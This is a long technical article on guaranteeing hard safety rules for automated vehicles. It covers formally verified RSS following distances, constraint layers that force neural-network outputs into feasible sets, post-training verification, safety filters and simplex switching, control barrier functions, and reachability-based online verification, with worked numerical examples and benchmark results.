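They acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere. To some extent it is, since the whole guarantee now depends on choosing the right domain, and a wrong choice can be very dangerous. A car in the 0.6–1.0g column that keeps 40.5 metres behind a leader with good brakes would need at least 338 metres if its tyres were actually on ice. Still, the division lets engineers see which part they can prove and which part they must support with data. A developer can also measure how often the car mistakes ice for dry road, but couldn't measure the error in a single distance picked for all conditions.

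### Proofs that a computer has checked

Hasuo wrote in 2022 that no computer had checked the existing proofs of RSS rules, and he expected human errors in the proofs for complicated situations. The missing condition on b and B shows that errors are possible even in the simplest situation.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, produced such a proof with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the cars can have any permitted acceleration at each step, so the proof covers every controller that stays within the rules. The key is to use the comparison of stopping points as a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. The model explicitly requires b to be smaller than B. They also proved the rule for cars that approach each other in the same lane.

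Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS distance is the smallest safe distance under its assumptions. If the gap is any shorter, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. Developers can therefore shorten the gap only by assuming less extreme behaviour, improving the car, or permitting another response. Hasuo mentions work by de Iaco and colleagues in which the following car can swerve as well as brake, so a much shorter distance is enough when there is room to swerve.

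Strauss and Mitsch also translated their verified controllers into Python and proved that the translation preserves safety, assuming for simplicity that computers calculate with exact real numbers. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one step too long, and the car later crashed. A monitor derived from the proof raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

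Their proofs do not cover sideways movement, which is harder because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first. They also leave out tyre friction, so the machine-checked theorem takes as given the quantities that Koopman and colleagues consider uncertain. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends formal proof to intersections and reports that a condition found this way was safe in experiments without being too conservative. Each new situation needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo warns that the number of situations is huge.

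### What the parameters do to traffic

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars 4.5 metres long drive in one lane at 20 m/s with gaps of 40.4 metres, about 1,600 pass each hour. With gaps of 95.5 metres, 720 pass. At 25 m/s with gaps of 727 metres, about 120 pass. These figures are for perfectly steady traffic. On a real road, other drivers would move into the long gaps, and the car would have to brake each time to restore its distance.

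The theorem covers only collisions. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the RSS distance to aircraft in urban air corridors, notes that the rule guarantees safety but guarantees nothing about its effect on traffic flow. Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 simulation study by Mattas and colleagues that compared motorway traffic under RSS with human driving for various parameter values.

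One way to choose the parameters is to copy human drivers. Hasuo quotes values from a study by Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated them on recordings of everyday driving: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At 20 m/s these give a gap of 34.1 metres. But *VLM-CASE* (2026), drawing on several such studies, concludes that parameters matching average human behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and unnecessarily cautious in normal ones. Being too lax is a problem for a hard constraint, which has to hold even on the worst road in its domain.

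*VLM-CASE* proposes adjusting the parameters while the car drives, using information about the surroundings from a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text. This resembles the switching between small domains and has the same weakness. If the network mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, the car will do the distance calculation correctly but with the wrong value of b.

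## How is a rule built into the network itself?

Engineers can make a neural network obey the RSS following-distance rule by adding a constraint layer, a final stage that maps the raw output into the feasible set. If the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, the layer can simply replace the raw acceleration a with min(a, −4). If the gap is safe, it leaves a unchanged. Rules that link several outputs are harder to build in, and rules about obstacles are harder still.

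### Parts that already enforce limits

Min and Azizan point out that many ordinary networks contain parts that enforce simple rules. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Multiplying the result by 70 and subtracting 35 gives a steering angle that always lies between −35 and 35 degrees. ReLU, or max(0, z), keeps an output from falling below zero. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of several possible manoeuvres.

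These functions limit outputs one at a time or fix a single sum, but a planned trajectory needs other kinds of rules. For example, if the network outputs a position every tenth of a second and the speed limit is 50 km/h, each position may be at most 1.39 metres beyond the one before, so the limit on one output depends on another output.

### One linear rule

A rule like this is linear, meaning it has the form a·y ≤ b. Here y is the list of outputs, a is a list of coefficients, and a·y is the sum of each output times its coefficient. With two outputs, the acceptable points lie on one side of a straight line.

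Suppose that the raw output z is on the wrong side. Projection replaces it by the nearest acceptable point, and the shortest way to a line is at right angles to it, which is the direction of a. So set y = z − ta and choose t to put y exactly on the line:

a·(z − ta) = b, which gives t = (a·z − b)/‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. A point that already obeys the rule should stay where it is, so t must be zero when a·z is below b. The complete layer is therefore

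y = z − ta, with t = max(0, a·z − b)/‖a‖².

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least x times the second. In the standard form, the rule is −y₁ + xy₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, a raw output of (3, 5) breaks the rule by 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, t is 1, and the layer moves the output to (4, 4). At x = 2, the same raw output breaks the rule by 7, and the layer moves it to (4.4, 2.2). The coefficients depend on the input, so the line that the layer enforces changes with the input.

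Developers can train the network with this layer attached, because training uses slopes to adjust the weights and the formula has a well-defined slope almost everywhere. Adding the layer only after training can work badly. For example, a network trained to minimise travel time with no speed limit learns to command ever higher speeds. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with this problem, in which training without the constraints would never have converged on an answer.

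### Several linear rules at once

With more than one rule, there is usually no simple formula for the nearest acceptable point. Min and Azizan's HardNet-Aff gets round this by accepting a point that may not be the nearest. It handles rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the table A holds the coefficients of one rule, and l and u are the lower and upper limits. All three can change with the input. The layer is

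y = z + A⁺[max(0, l − Az) − max(0, Az − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Az lists the current values of the quantities that have limits, and the square brackets list how far each must rise or fall to come within its limits. A⁺ converts those changes into changes to the outputs. If we multiply the formula by A, AA⁺ cancels out, so Ay equals Az plus exactly the required changes. Every quantity ends up within its limits, and those already within them keep their values.

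For example, a network might plan two speeds half a second apart. The first may not exceed 14 m/s, and the second may differ from the first by at most 1 m/s. A raw plan of (15, 15) breaks the first rule but satisfies the second. HardNet-Aff lowers the first speed to 14 and keeps the difference at zero, which gives (14, 14), although the nearest acceptable plan was (14, 15).

The guarantee assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output. It also assumes that A has full row rank (no row is a linear combination of the others). The number of two-sided rules therefore can't exceed the number of outputs.

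Driving would quickly violate the second assumption. The plan (14, 15) was acceptable only because nothing capped the second speed. Adding that cap gives three rules on two outputs. The rule on the difference is then a combination of the two caps, so the inverse in A⁺ no longer exists. A generalised inverse can replace it, but the layer then turns a raw plan of (15, 14) into (14.33, 13.67), which still breaks the first cap.

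Rules that almost repeat each other can also lead to a very bad plan, even when the output satisfies them all. Suppose one rule limits y₁ and another limits y₁ + 0.01y₂. To lower y₁ by 0.1 while keeping y₁ + 0.01y₂ unchanged, HardNet-Aff has to raise y₂ by 10.

*CAffNet* allows any number of rules. If the raw output breaks a rule, the layer calculates, for each possible combination of rules, a point where every rule in the combination is exactly at its limit. It discards the points that break any other rule and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. If an acceptable output exists, at least one point always remains, because the acceptable outputs form a region with flat sides, and such a region always has a corner, edge or face where some of the rules are at their limits. When a combination allows more than one point, such as any position along an edge, a second network learns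 which one to use.

In the example with two speeds, four one-sided rules give 10 combinations, and (15, 14) correctly becomes (14, 14). But 20 one-sided rules on 10 outputs give more than 600,000 combinations, and evaluating the formula for each one may be too slow for a planner that issues ten trajectories a second.

### What universal approximation promises

Min and Azizan prove a universal approximation theorem that addresses the concern that enforcing rules might prevent a network from learning good behaviour. The classical version states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Their version gives the same guarantee for networks with their layer, provided the function obeys the rules.

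Projection moves an output to the nearest point of a set. If the set is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, projection never moves an output further from any point in the set. So if the ideal output is in the set, the corrected output is at least as close to it as the raw output was. HardNet-Aff can move an output further from the ideal, but only by a limited factor, so a sufficiently accurate raw network still gives an accurate result.

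The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may fail to find them, and the network may need to be impractically large. The theorem also concerns only how closely the network can match a target function, so a network trained on data from bad drivers who obey the written rules can learn to drive like them.

Correct rules can improve accuracy. In Min and Azizan's test with 50 training points, the network with the layer had a mean squared error of 0.16 over the full range, compared with 1.85 for a plain network. Much of the range had no training examples, so the rules supplied information missing from the data. In another test, networks had to choose 100 numbers subject to 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet-Aff broke none of them and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's score. It took 7 milliseconds to process the test set, compared with 1,182 for the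 solver. The plain network scored far better than both, but it did so by breaking all 50 equations.

### Approaching the feasible set in steps

Some limits are curved, such as the friction rule, which confines the combined braking and turning acceleration to a circle. A single circle is easy to enforce because the layer can shrink the acceleration without changing its direction. On a dry road with a limit of 7.8 m/s², a command to brake and turn at 6 m/s² each becomes 5.5 m/s² each. The friction rule is a simple case of a second-order cone constraint, which limits the length of a list of numbers by a quantity that may itself vary. When such a rule is combined with a few dozen others, there is generally no formula for the nearest point that satisfies them all.

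Πnet handles these combinations if the feasible set is convex. It treats the set as the overlap of two simpler sets that are each easy to project onto. One contains the points that satisfy the equations, and the other contains the points within the separate upper and lower limits. The layer projects onto the two sets in turn, with a correction at each step so that the sequence moves towards the point in the overlap nearest to the network's original output.

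A simpler version of the procedure projects back and forth between a horizontal line and a diagonal one that cross at (0, 0). From (1, 0), projecting onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5), and projecting back onto the horizontal line gives (0.5, 0). Each round halves the distance to the crossing, which is about 0.001 after ten rounds and never reaches zero. Πnet has the same limitation because it stops after a fixed number of steps. At that point, its output satisfies the equations but may still break the other limits slightly, so the rules are "satisfied to a tolerance".

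Whether this error matters depends on the rule. If the tolerance is a millimetre, an engineer can require the car to stay 1.501 metres from a cyclist instead of 1.5, and it will still keep at least 1.5 metres away. This works only if the error stays below a millimetre for every input, including untested ones. Closed-form formulas avoid the problem almost entirely, since their only error comes from the computer's rounding.

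Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on 1,024 problems with linear rules and an uneven cost function. On the vast majority, Πnet broke no rule by more than 0.001 and its cost was within 5% of a conventional solver's. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 rules, it took a median of 6.3 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with about 10 seconds for the solver. In a smaller test of a network learning to steer a point towards a target, all 1,000 answers satisfied the rules to within 0.001, and their cost was on average 0.02% above the best possible.

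Πnet's speed advantage disappears on easier problems. With 100 outputs and a convex cost function, a solver set up for repeated use took 0.6 milliseconds and Πnet took 5.5. Πnet did much better when it solved 1,024 problems at once. A car that needs only one plan at a time and has a simple cost function may be better off with the solver.

The same paper applies Πnet to fleets of up to 15 vehicles, each with a given starting point and destination. The rules cover the equations of motion, the edges of the workspace, and limits on speed, acceleration and how abruptly acceleration changes. The network learns to save effort, avoid unattractive areas and spread the fleet over the space. The fleet results are pictures of plausible paths, without violation rates or run times. None of the rules prevents collisions between vehicles, so a plan could satisfy every constraint and still include a collision.

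DC3, a method from 2021, uses a network to predict some of the outputs and calculates the others from the equations. It then corrects the outputs in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the remaining violations fastest. This works for many kinds of rule but does not guarantee compliance in general, and the result depends on the number and size of the steps. With its default settings, DC3 failed to train on the problems with 1,000 outputs. It trained after Grontas and colleagues reduced the step size, but its violations were still too large for practical use.

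Calculating some outputs from others can also fail. Min and Azizan give the equation xy₁ + (x − 1)y₂ = 1. A network that predicts y₁ can usually solve for y₂, but at x = 1 the second term is zero, so the equation doesn't determine y₂. Predicting y₂ instead fails at x = 0, so neither choice works for every input.

### Why obstacles are harder

Suppose a parked van blocks the middle of a wide road. The car can pass 2 metres to the left of the van's centre or 2 metres to the right. The average of those two plans goes through the van, so the set of acceptable positions is not convex.

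Projection moves a raw plan 10 centimetres to the left of the van's centre to the left-hand side, and one 10 centimetres to the right to the right-hand side. A small change in the camera image can therefore send the car round the other side of the van. Training adjusts the network in small steps, which can improve its path on one side but don't test whether the other side would be better.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting commands instead of positions, as Min and Azizan did in their simulation with two obstacles, but this requires known equations of motion.

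In *HardNet++* (2026), Min and Azizan, with Goertzen and Alim, extended their approach to curved and non-convex limits. The layer repeatedly replaces each curved limit with its tangent at the current output and makes a correction like HardNet-Aff's. A damping term shortens the steps, because a tangent is accurate only nearby. It also lets the output move slightly towards limits that it already satisfies. Without this freedom, the output can keep sliding along such a limit without ever reaching the feasible set.

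If a round obstacle has a radius of 1 and the raw position is 0.5 from its centre, one step with the paper's damping moves the position to 1.08 from the centre, just outside the obstacle. A position exactly at the centre does not move, because the tangent there is flat and gives no direction. The proof that violations shrink towards zero assumes that the layer never reaches such a point while a rule is still broken.

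The researchers tested HardNet++ on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to plan ten steps of motion to get past an elliptical obstacle. Each plan had 50 outputs and had to satisfy 80 rules, and the layer made 500 corrections to each plan. Across 100 starting positions, the plans' objective values (lower is better) were 1.4% higher than a conventional solver's on average and 18% higher at worst. DC3's were 13.6% higher than the solver's on average and more than double at worst. The paper gives no run times.

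If one unit in the simulation is a metre, the HardNet++ plans entered the forbidden area by at most about 4 millimetres, and the DC3 plans by up to about 5 centimetres. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but HardNet++ broke them by up to 0.058, or about 6 centimetres if the error was in position. A vehicle following a HardNet++ plan can therefore hit the obstacle even if the plan avoids it. 100 tests without a larger error show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of starting positions would produce one.

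*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) divides the acceptable outputs into convex regions with flat sides, which avoids gradual correction. For the parked van, these would be the spaces to its left and right. A second network estimates how far the raw output is from each region, and the layer projects the output onto the region estimated to be closest. If the estimate is wrong, the car may take the less convenient side, but its output is still in an acceptable region. The layer uses an exact test to exclude empty regions.

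The projection requires a numerical solver, which stops once its error is within a set tolerance. In one test by Grontas and colleagues, the same kind of solver left a small average violation of 0.00005, but ShardNet's theorem assumes the violation is zero.

Chung and Kousik tested their method, ShardNet, on a mass that a controller pushes along a line. The controller had to imitate a simple formula while keeping the mass's position and speed within two overlapping or adjoining regions. A network trained in the ordinary way imitated the formula with an error of only 0.000008 but often broke the rule. Repairing that network after training removed the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet satisfied the rule even before training and reached an error of 0.3.

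In a harder version, another network had learned which states and commands were safe. Chung and Kousik ran 3,000 simulations of ten steps each. When they verified the learned safe set first, ShardNet caused no violations. Without verification, 0.67% of the runs broke the safety rule, and in 0.17% the controller reached a state with no acceptable command, because the layer was enforcing a safe set that was wrong. The learned sets consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 regions, even though the system was only a mass with a position and a speed. A car among several moving road users would need far more. The paper gives no run times, though it identifies the projection as the bottleneck.

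| Method | Rules | Compliance | Work for each output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet-Aff | Linear, no more than the number of outputs | Exact | One formula | Large jumps when rules nearly repeat each other |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear rules | Exact | One formula per combination of rules | Too many combinations |
| Πnet | Convex | Equations exact, the rest to a tolerance | Repeated projections | Cannot handle obstacles directly |
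| HardNet++ | Curved, including obstacles | To a tolerance, under conditions | 500 steps in the test | Can stall while a rule is broken |
| DC3 | Curved | No general guarantee | A few correction steps | Sensitive to the size of the steps |
| ShardNet | Several regions with flat sides | Exact apart from solver error | One solver call | Thousands of regions even for simple systems |

### Finding safe weights with a logic solver

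A network needs no constraint layer if its weights rule out every violation. DeepSaDe, by Goyal and colleagues, searches for such weights during training. It calculates the range of values that can reach the last layer from inputs within fixed bounds. A logic solver then finds last-layer weights that satisfy the rule over that whole range, while ordinary training guides the search towards accurate predictions.

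This method suits conditional rules, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of its size, since nothing has to correct its outputs. Training takes more computation, because the solver has to prove again that the network follows the rule as the weights change. If the rule changes after release, the developers have to retrain the network, whereas a constraint layer can take a new speed limit as an input.

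### Verifying a network after training

Developers can also train a network in the usual way and then try to prove that it obeys the rule. Giraud and colleagues did this for power grids by calculating the worst possible violation over a range of demands. Such proofs are difficult because each ReLU in the network can be either on or off. The network is linear and easy to check within any one on/off pattern, but a network with 64 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Exact verifiers can exclude most of these without examining each one, though the work still grows quickly with network size.

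Approximate verifiers are faster because they track only the range of each value. Suppose a network calculates ReLU(x) twice and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always zero. But if x lies between 0 and 1, each result also lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can show only that the output is between −1 and 1. It cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. Any rule such a verifier proves does hold, but a rule it cannot prove may still hold.

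False alarms can make a system too cautious. Chung and Kousik compared two ways of correcting a network that had learned a safe set. One treated every alarm as a real error, and the other first checked alarms with an exact method. Checking first produced a verified safe set three times as large, after 113 rounds of correction instead of 444. The network had a single hidden layer of 64 units, and the researchers warn that their exact methods scale poorly with the number of inputs. Correcting one error can also create another, so the process may never finish.

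Min and Azizan write that exact verifiers have not scaled to practical networks. Another problem in driving is that the rule has to specify which inputs it covers. An engineer can do this for "the gap is below 40 metres", which is a limit on a number that perception passes to the planner, but nobody can write "a cyclist is ahead" as limits on the millions of pixel values in a camera image.

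## How is a rule enforced from outside the network?

Proving that a network obeys a rule for every input is hard, but checking the one action it has just proposed is often much easier. A safety filter, also called a shield, is a program outside the network that makes this check and changes or replaces any action that fails it. The check does not depend on how the network works, so the network can be an end-to-end model with millions of parameters, and developers can retrain it without proving anything about it again.

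### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 works on filters that give hard guarantees both while a program learns from rewards and afterward. All of these filters need a test that labels each action in each situation as safe or unsafe. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The test also has to cover more than the next moment. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that would also pass. A car that starts in such a state therefore always has a safe action. Without this condition, a filter could allow each step towards a wall until the car was too close to stop.

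Suppose a car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². The test shows that only braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder is safe, but the network proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². Projection chooses the nearest safe action, which is braking at 2.5 m/s². Replacement discards the proposal and uses another safe action, either braking at a random rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² or a prepared fallback, such as braking at 5 m/s².

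Masking removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. If a network gives probabilities of 0.6 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding its speed and 0.1 to braking, and accelerating is unsafe, the mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. This is simple for a short list of actions, but the filter has to test every action on the list. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the filter needs a description of the whole safe set. Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first method for this case, which works only if the safe set is roughly box-shaped.

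Replacement needs the least information, because a single safe action is enough. A well-known 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues translates temporal-logic rules into a shield. The learning program ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that is safe. The work of building the shield grows exponentially with the number of possible situations, so the method suits small grid worlds better than street driving.

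### What happened in the benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks. One was to balance a pendulum upright. The other was to keep a drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The researchers first computed a set of states that a suitable controller could always keep the drone inside, as long as the disturbances stayed within known limits. They then trained five learning algorithms from ten random starting points each.

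No filtered system broke the safety rule. The drone results below come from 30 flights after training. The rewards are negative, so a value closer to zero is better. "Replacement" means choosing a random safe action. "Interventions" means the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

| Learning algorithm | No filter: reward (violation rate) | Replacement: reward (interventions) | Projection: reward (interventions) |
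|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 (95%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 (96%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (94%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 (0%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |

In the first three rows, the filters improved the reward greatly, but mainly because the unfiltered systems had failed to learn the task. The last row is a fairer test of how much a filter reduces reward, because there the unfiltered system learned to hover. Replacement barely reduced its reward, while projection made it three times worse. The unfiltered system had no measurable violations, but by the 3/n rule, its 30 clean flights are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

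Masking gave the best reward with TD3, at −0.16, and the worst with continuous PPO, at −0.43. Replacement did best on average across all five algorithms. The researchers recommend against projection unless a developer already has the necessary equations. Projection puts the action at the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors can then prevent the solver from finding an answer.

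How the system learns from an intervention matters as much as the choice of method. The filter enforced the rule, and when the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at each intervention, the network learned to rely on the filter less. Projection with the last algorithm in the table improved from −0.34 to −0.24, and interventions fell from 46% to 2%.

Another option is to train the network as if it had chosen the replacement action itself. When replacement was trained this way with the same algorithm, PPO, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42 and interventions rose from 2% to 82%. PPO is designed for training data that come from the network's own recent choices, but the filter chose the replacement actions.

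These are small tasks with no other road users, so the ranking may not hold for driving. Krasowski and colleagues asked for tests with more complicated rules, such as waiting at a red light. Later work on driving has moved in this direction and usually filters whole trajectories instead of single actions. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), for example, repair a trajectory that breaks traffic rules instead of planning a new one. Their method uses a logic solver and a calculation of where the car can go to determine whether a repair is possible and which kind. They tested it in detailed simulators and on a real vehicle.

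### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The simplex architecture is an older form of replacement. It combines an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, with a baseline controller, which is simple enough to verify but may drive slowly or uncomfortably. A decision module lets the advanced controller drive for as long as possible and switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical. The safety proof has to cover the baseline controller, the switch and the vehicle's physics, but not the inner workings of the advanced controller.

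RSS fits this design well. The decision module monitors the safe following distance, and the baseline controller carries out the proper response when the gap is about to become too short. The network resumes control once the gap is comfortably safe again.

The switch must happen before the rule is broken, because the network keeps control until then. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, worked out the timing for a car that has to stop at a marked place on the hard shoulder. The remaining distance must never fall below the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Their decision module switches if maximum acceleration by the network over the next two control cycles could leave the car too little distance to stop.

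At 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, it could travel about 4 metres in two cycles and reach 20.4 m/s, and it would then need 41.6 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when about 45.7 metres remain. With 0.5-second cycles, it would have to switch at 69.4 metres. A faster computer lets the network drive longer without weakening the guarantee.

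Engineers can also stack several baseline controllers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes a car that has to merge between other vehicles and stop on the shoulder. One controller guarantees that the car avoids collisions and reaches the stopping place, but only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a plain RSS controller takes over and guarantees only that the car avoids collisions, provided that the weaker assumptions of RSS still hold. The proof covers both cases.

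The US Air Force has used a related design, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller is the human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to pull up, the autopilot rolls the wings level, climbs, and returns control to the pilot. The system intervenes late because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch it off if it kept interrupting them.

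### Control barrier functions

A simplex switch gives the network either full control or none. A control barrier function tightens the limit on the network's commands gradually as danger approaches. The rule is the one that Min and Azizan's simulated vehicle obeyed, with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose an obstacle stands 50 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A natural choice for h is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

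h = d − v²/(2b) = 50 − 400/10 = 10 metres.

The distance d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance changes at the rate va/b, where a is the acceleration and is negative when the car brakes. So dh/dt = −v − va/b, which is −20 − 4a here. With α = 1 per second, the rule becomes

−20 − 4a ≥ −10, which gives a ≤ −2.5.

The car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, whatever the network proposed. If the network has already commanded 3 m/s² of braking, the filter changes nothing. If it has commanded acceleration, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5. The general limit is

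a ≤ −b + αhb/v.

When h reaches zero, the last term disappears and the car must brake at its full 5 m/s². The limit never requires harder braking than that while h is positive, so some command always satisfies it.

The constant α sets how early the filter acts. With α = 1, a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s must start braking 60 metres from the obstacle. With α = 2, it can wait until 50 metres but must then brake more sharply. Both settings are safe in theory, but the choice affects comfort and how often the filter overrides the network.

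Including the stopping distance in h makes its rate of change depend on acceleration, so the rule can limit the command. If h were only the distance to the obstacle, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not include acceleration, and the rule would put no limit on the command. For a moving car ahead, the engineer can add that car's own stopping distance to h, which gives the comparison of stopping points used in the RSS proof. Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find when several obstacles are moving, and that the work of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system.

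This kind of filter is a form of projection because it finds the nearest permitted command, which a computer can do quickly if the equations of motion have a suitable form. Its guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car in the example needs all 50 metres to stop. The true margin is already zero, but the filter calculates 10 metres and requires only gentle braking, so the car will hit the obstacle. A delay is just as dangerous, because at 20 m/s half a second without braking uses up the whole 10 metres.

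### Checking a plan against everything others could do

It may not be possible to write a single formula for danger at a junction with a cyclist, two cars and a pedestrian. Another approach is to compute each road user's reachable set, which is every place they could occupy at each future moment. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) accepts a plan if the space occupied by the automated vehicle never overlaps with the space that others could occupy at the same time. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee covers only the behaviour and measurement errors that the model includes.

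These sets grow quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s on a street with a 50 km/h limit, and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². It could be 6 to 11.5 metres further on after one second, and about 6 to 25 metres after two. If the ego vehicle had to avoid that whole stretch, plus both neighbouring lanes in case the other car swerved, it could hardly move in traffic.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) limit the sets to what traffic rules allow, including lawful actions that are unlikely. A car facing a red light on a side road therefore does not block the junction, because it may not enter. They call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the rules.

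The filter only has to prove that a short piece of the network's plan, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, is safe. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a junction and has a verified fallback in memory, which is to brake to a stop before the line. The network proposes driving through. The filter checks whether the car, after following this proposal for one more time step, could still reach a safe state without entering any place that other road users could lawfully occupy. If it could, the car takes the step and stores the manoeuvre that reaches that state as its new fallback. Otherwise it carries out the old fallback, which the filter has already checked against the same lawful behaviour.

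*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states the two assumptions this argument needs. The car must start with a safe fallback, and the computed sets must contain everywhere other road users could actually go, though the sets may be larger than necessary. The fallback must also end in a state that stays safe, since a manoeuvre that avoids a collision for three seconds may only postpone it.

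A stored fallback also helps with time limits. If the computer hasn't finished checking a new plan when the next step is due, the car can begin the fallback. Repeated delays would make it brake constantly, though, so the check still needs to be fast. Pek lists slow computation as one of the main weaknesses of earlier online verification, which could not keep up with planners that issue 20 or more plans a second. Many earlier methods also provided no alternative when a plan failed the check.

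Pek and colleagues tested their filter on dangerous urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users and the filter had to provide all of the collision avoidance. This demanding test provides less evidence about whether the car would be pleasant to ride in or drive behind. Tech Briefs quotes Althoff, one of the developers, as saying that simulations based on drives through Munich showed no loss of driving performance. However, recorded road users cannot react to the car, so such tests may miss the problems that an unexpected stop causes for traffic behind it.

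### How cautious does a filter have to be?

Gentle fallbacks make a filter more cautious, as *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.7 seconds, but one that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds. The filter has to predict other road users until the car stops, and their reachable sets grow over that time, so a longer stop makes the filter reject more plans. The paper uses a fallback of 4 m/s² as a compromise. A harsher fallback would let the car drive more freely on most trips, but the stop would be rougher on the rare occasions when it is needed.

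*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with a filter at a junction that coordinates connected vehicles. The junction computes all the safe ways through for an approaching vehicle and sends it limits on its acceleration. Some of these routes involve crossing very slowly, so reserving enough space and time for all of them would block the vehicles behind unnecessarily. The researchers therefore have each vehicle announce when it will enter and where it will leave, and discard the trajectories that do not fit. In a simulated four-way junction, the calculations ran in real time for several scenarios.

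They managed this partly by reducing the vehicle's state to four numbers: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, tracks that state on a grid. With 100 grid points for each number, four numbers give 100 million cells and five would give 10 billion. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method infeasible beyond four numbers. With other ways of computing reachable sets, the computation grows more slowly, but the sets are restricted to certain shapes.

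One way to make a filter less cautious is to learn how other drivers behave. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) updates its reachable sets from observations during the drive and plans a contingency trajectory alongside the normal one. Its safety theorem assumes that a fallback such as controlled braking can keep the car safe beyond the end of the plan. Smaller sets give the car more room, but a driver who has been calm for ten minutes may still brake hard, and the theorem does not cover that braking if the learned set excludes it.

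### Filters for learned and language-model planners

*SanDRA* lets a language model choose the manoeuvre and checks each choice with two kinds of prediction. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, and their full reachable sets to rule out collisions. A wrong prediction about another driver may therefore cause a traffic violation but should not cause a crash. The system also computes fallback solutions in parallel, each ending in a state that remains safe indefinitely.

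*AutoAgent0* (2026) accepts a proposed trajectory only if its driving score reaches a minimum. If none of the network's proposals passes, the system looks for a recovery manoeuvre and applies the same kind of check to it. During the manoeuvre, simpler checks continue with new observations and can interrupt it. If no acceptable trajectory exists, the car brakes.

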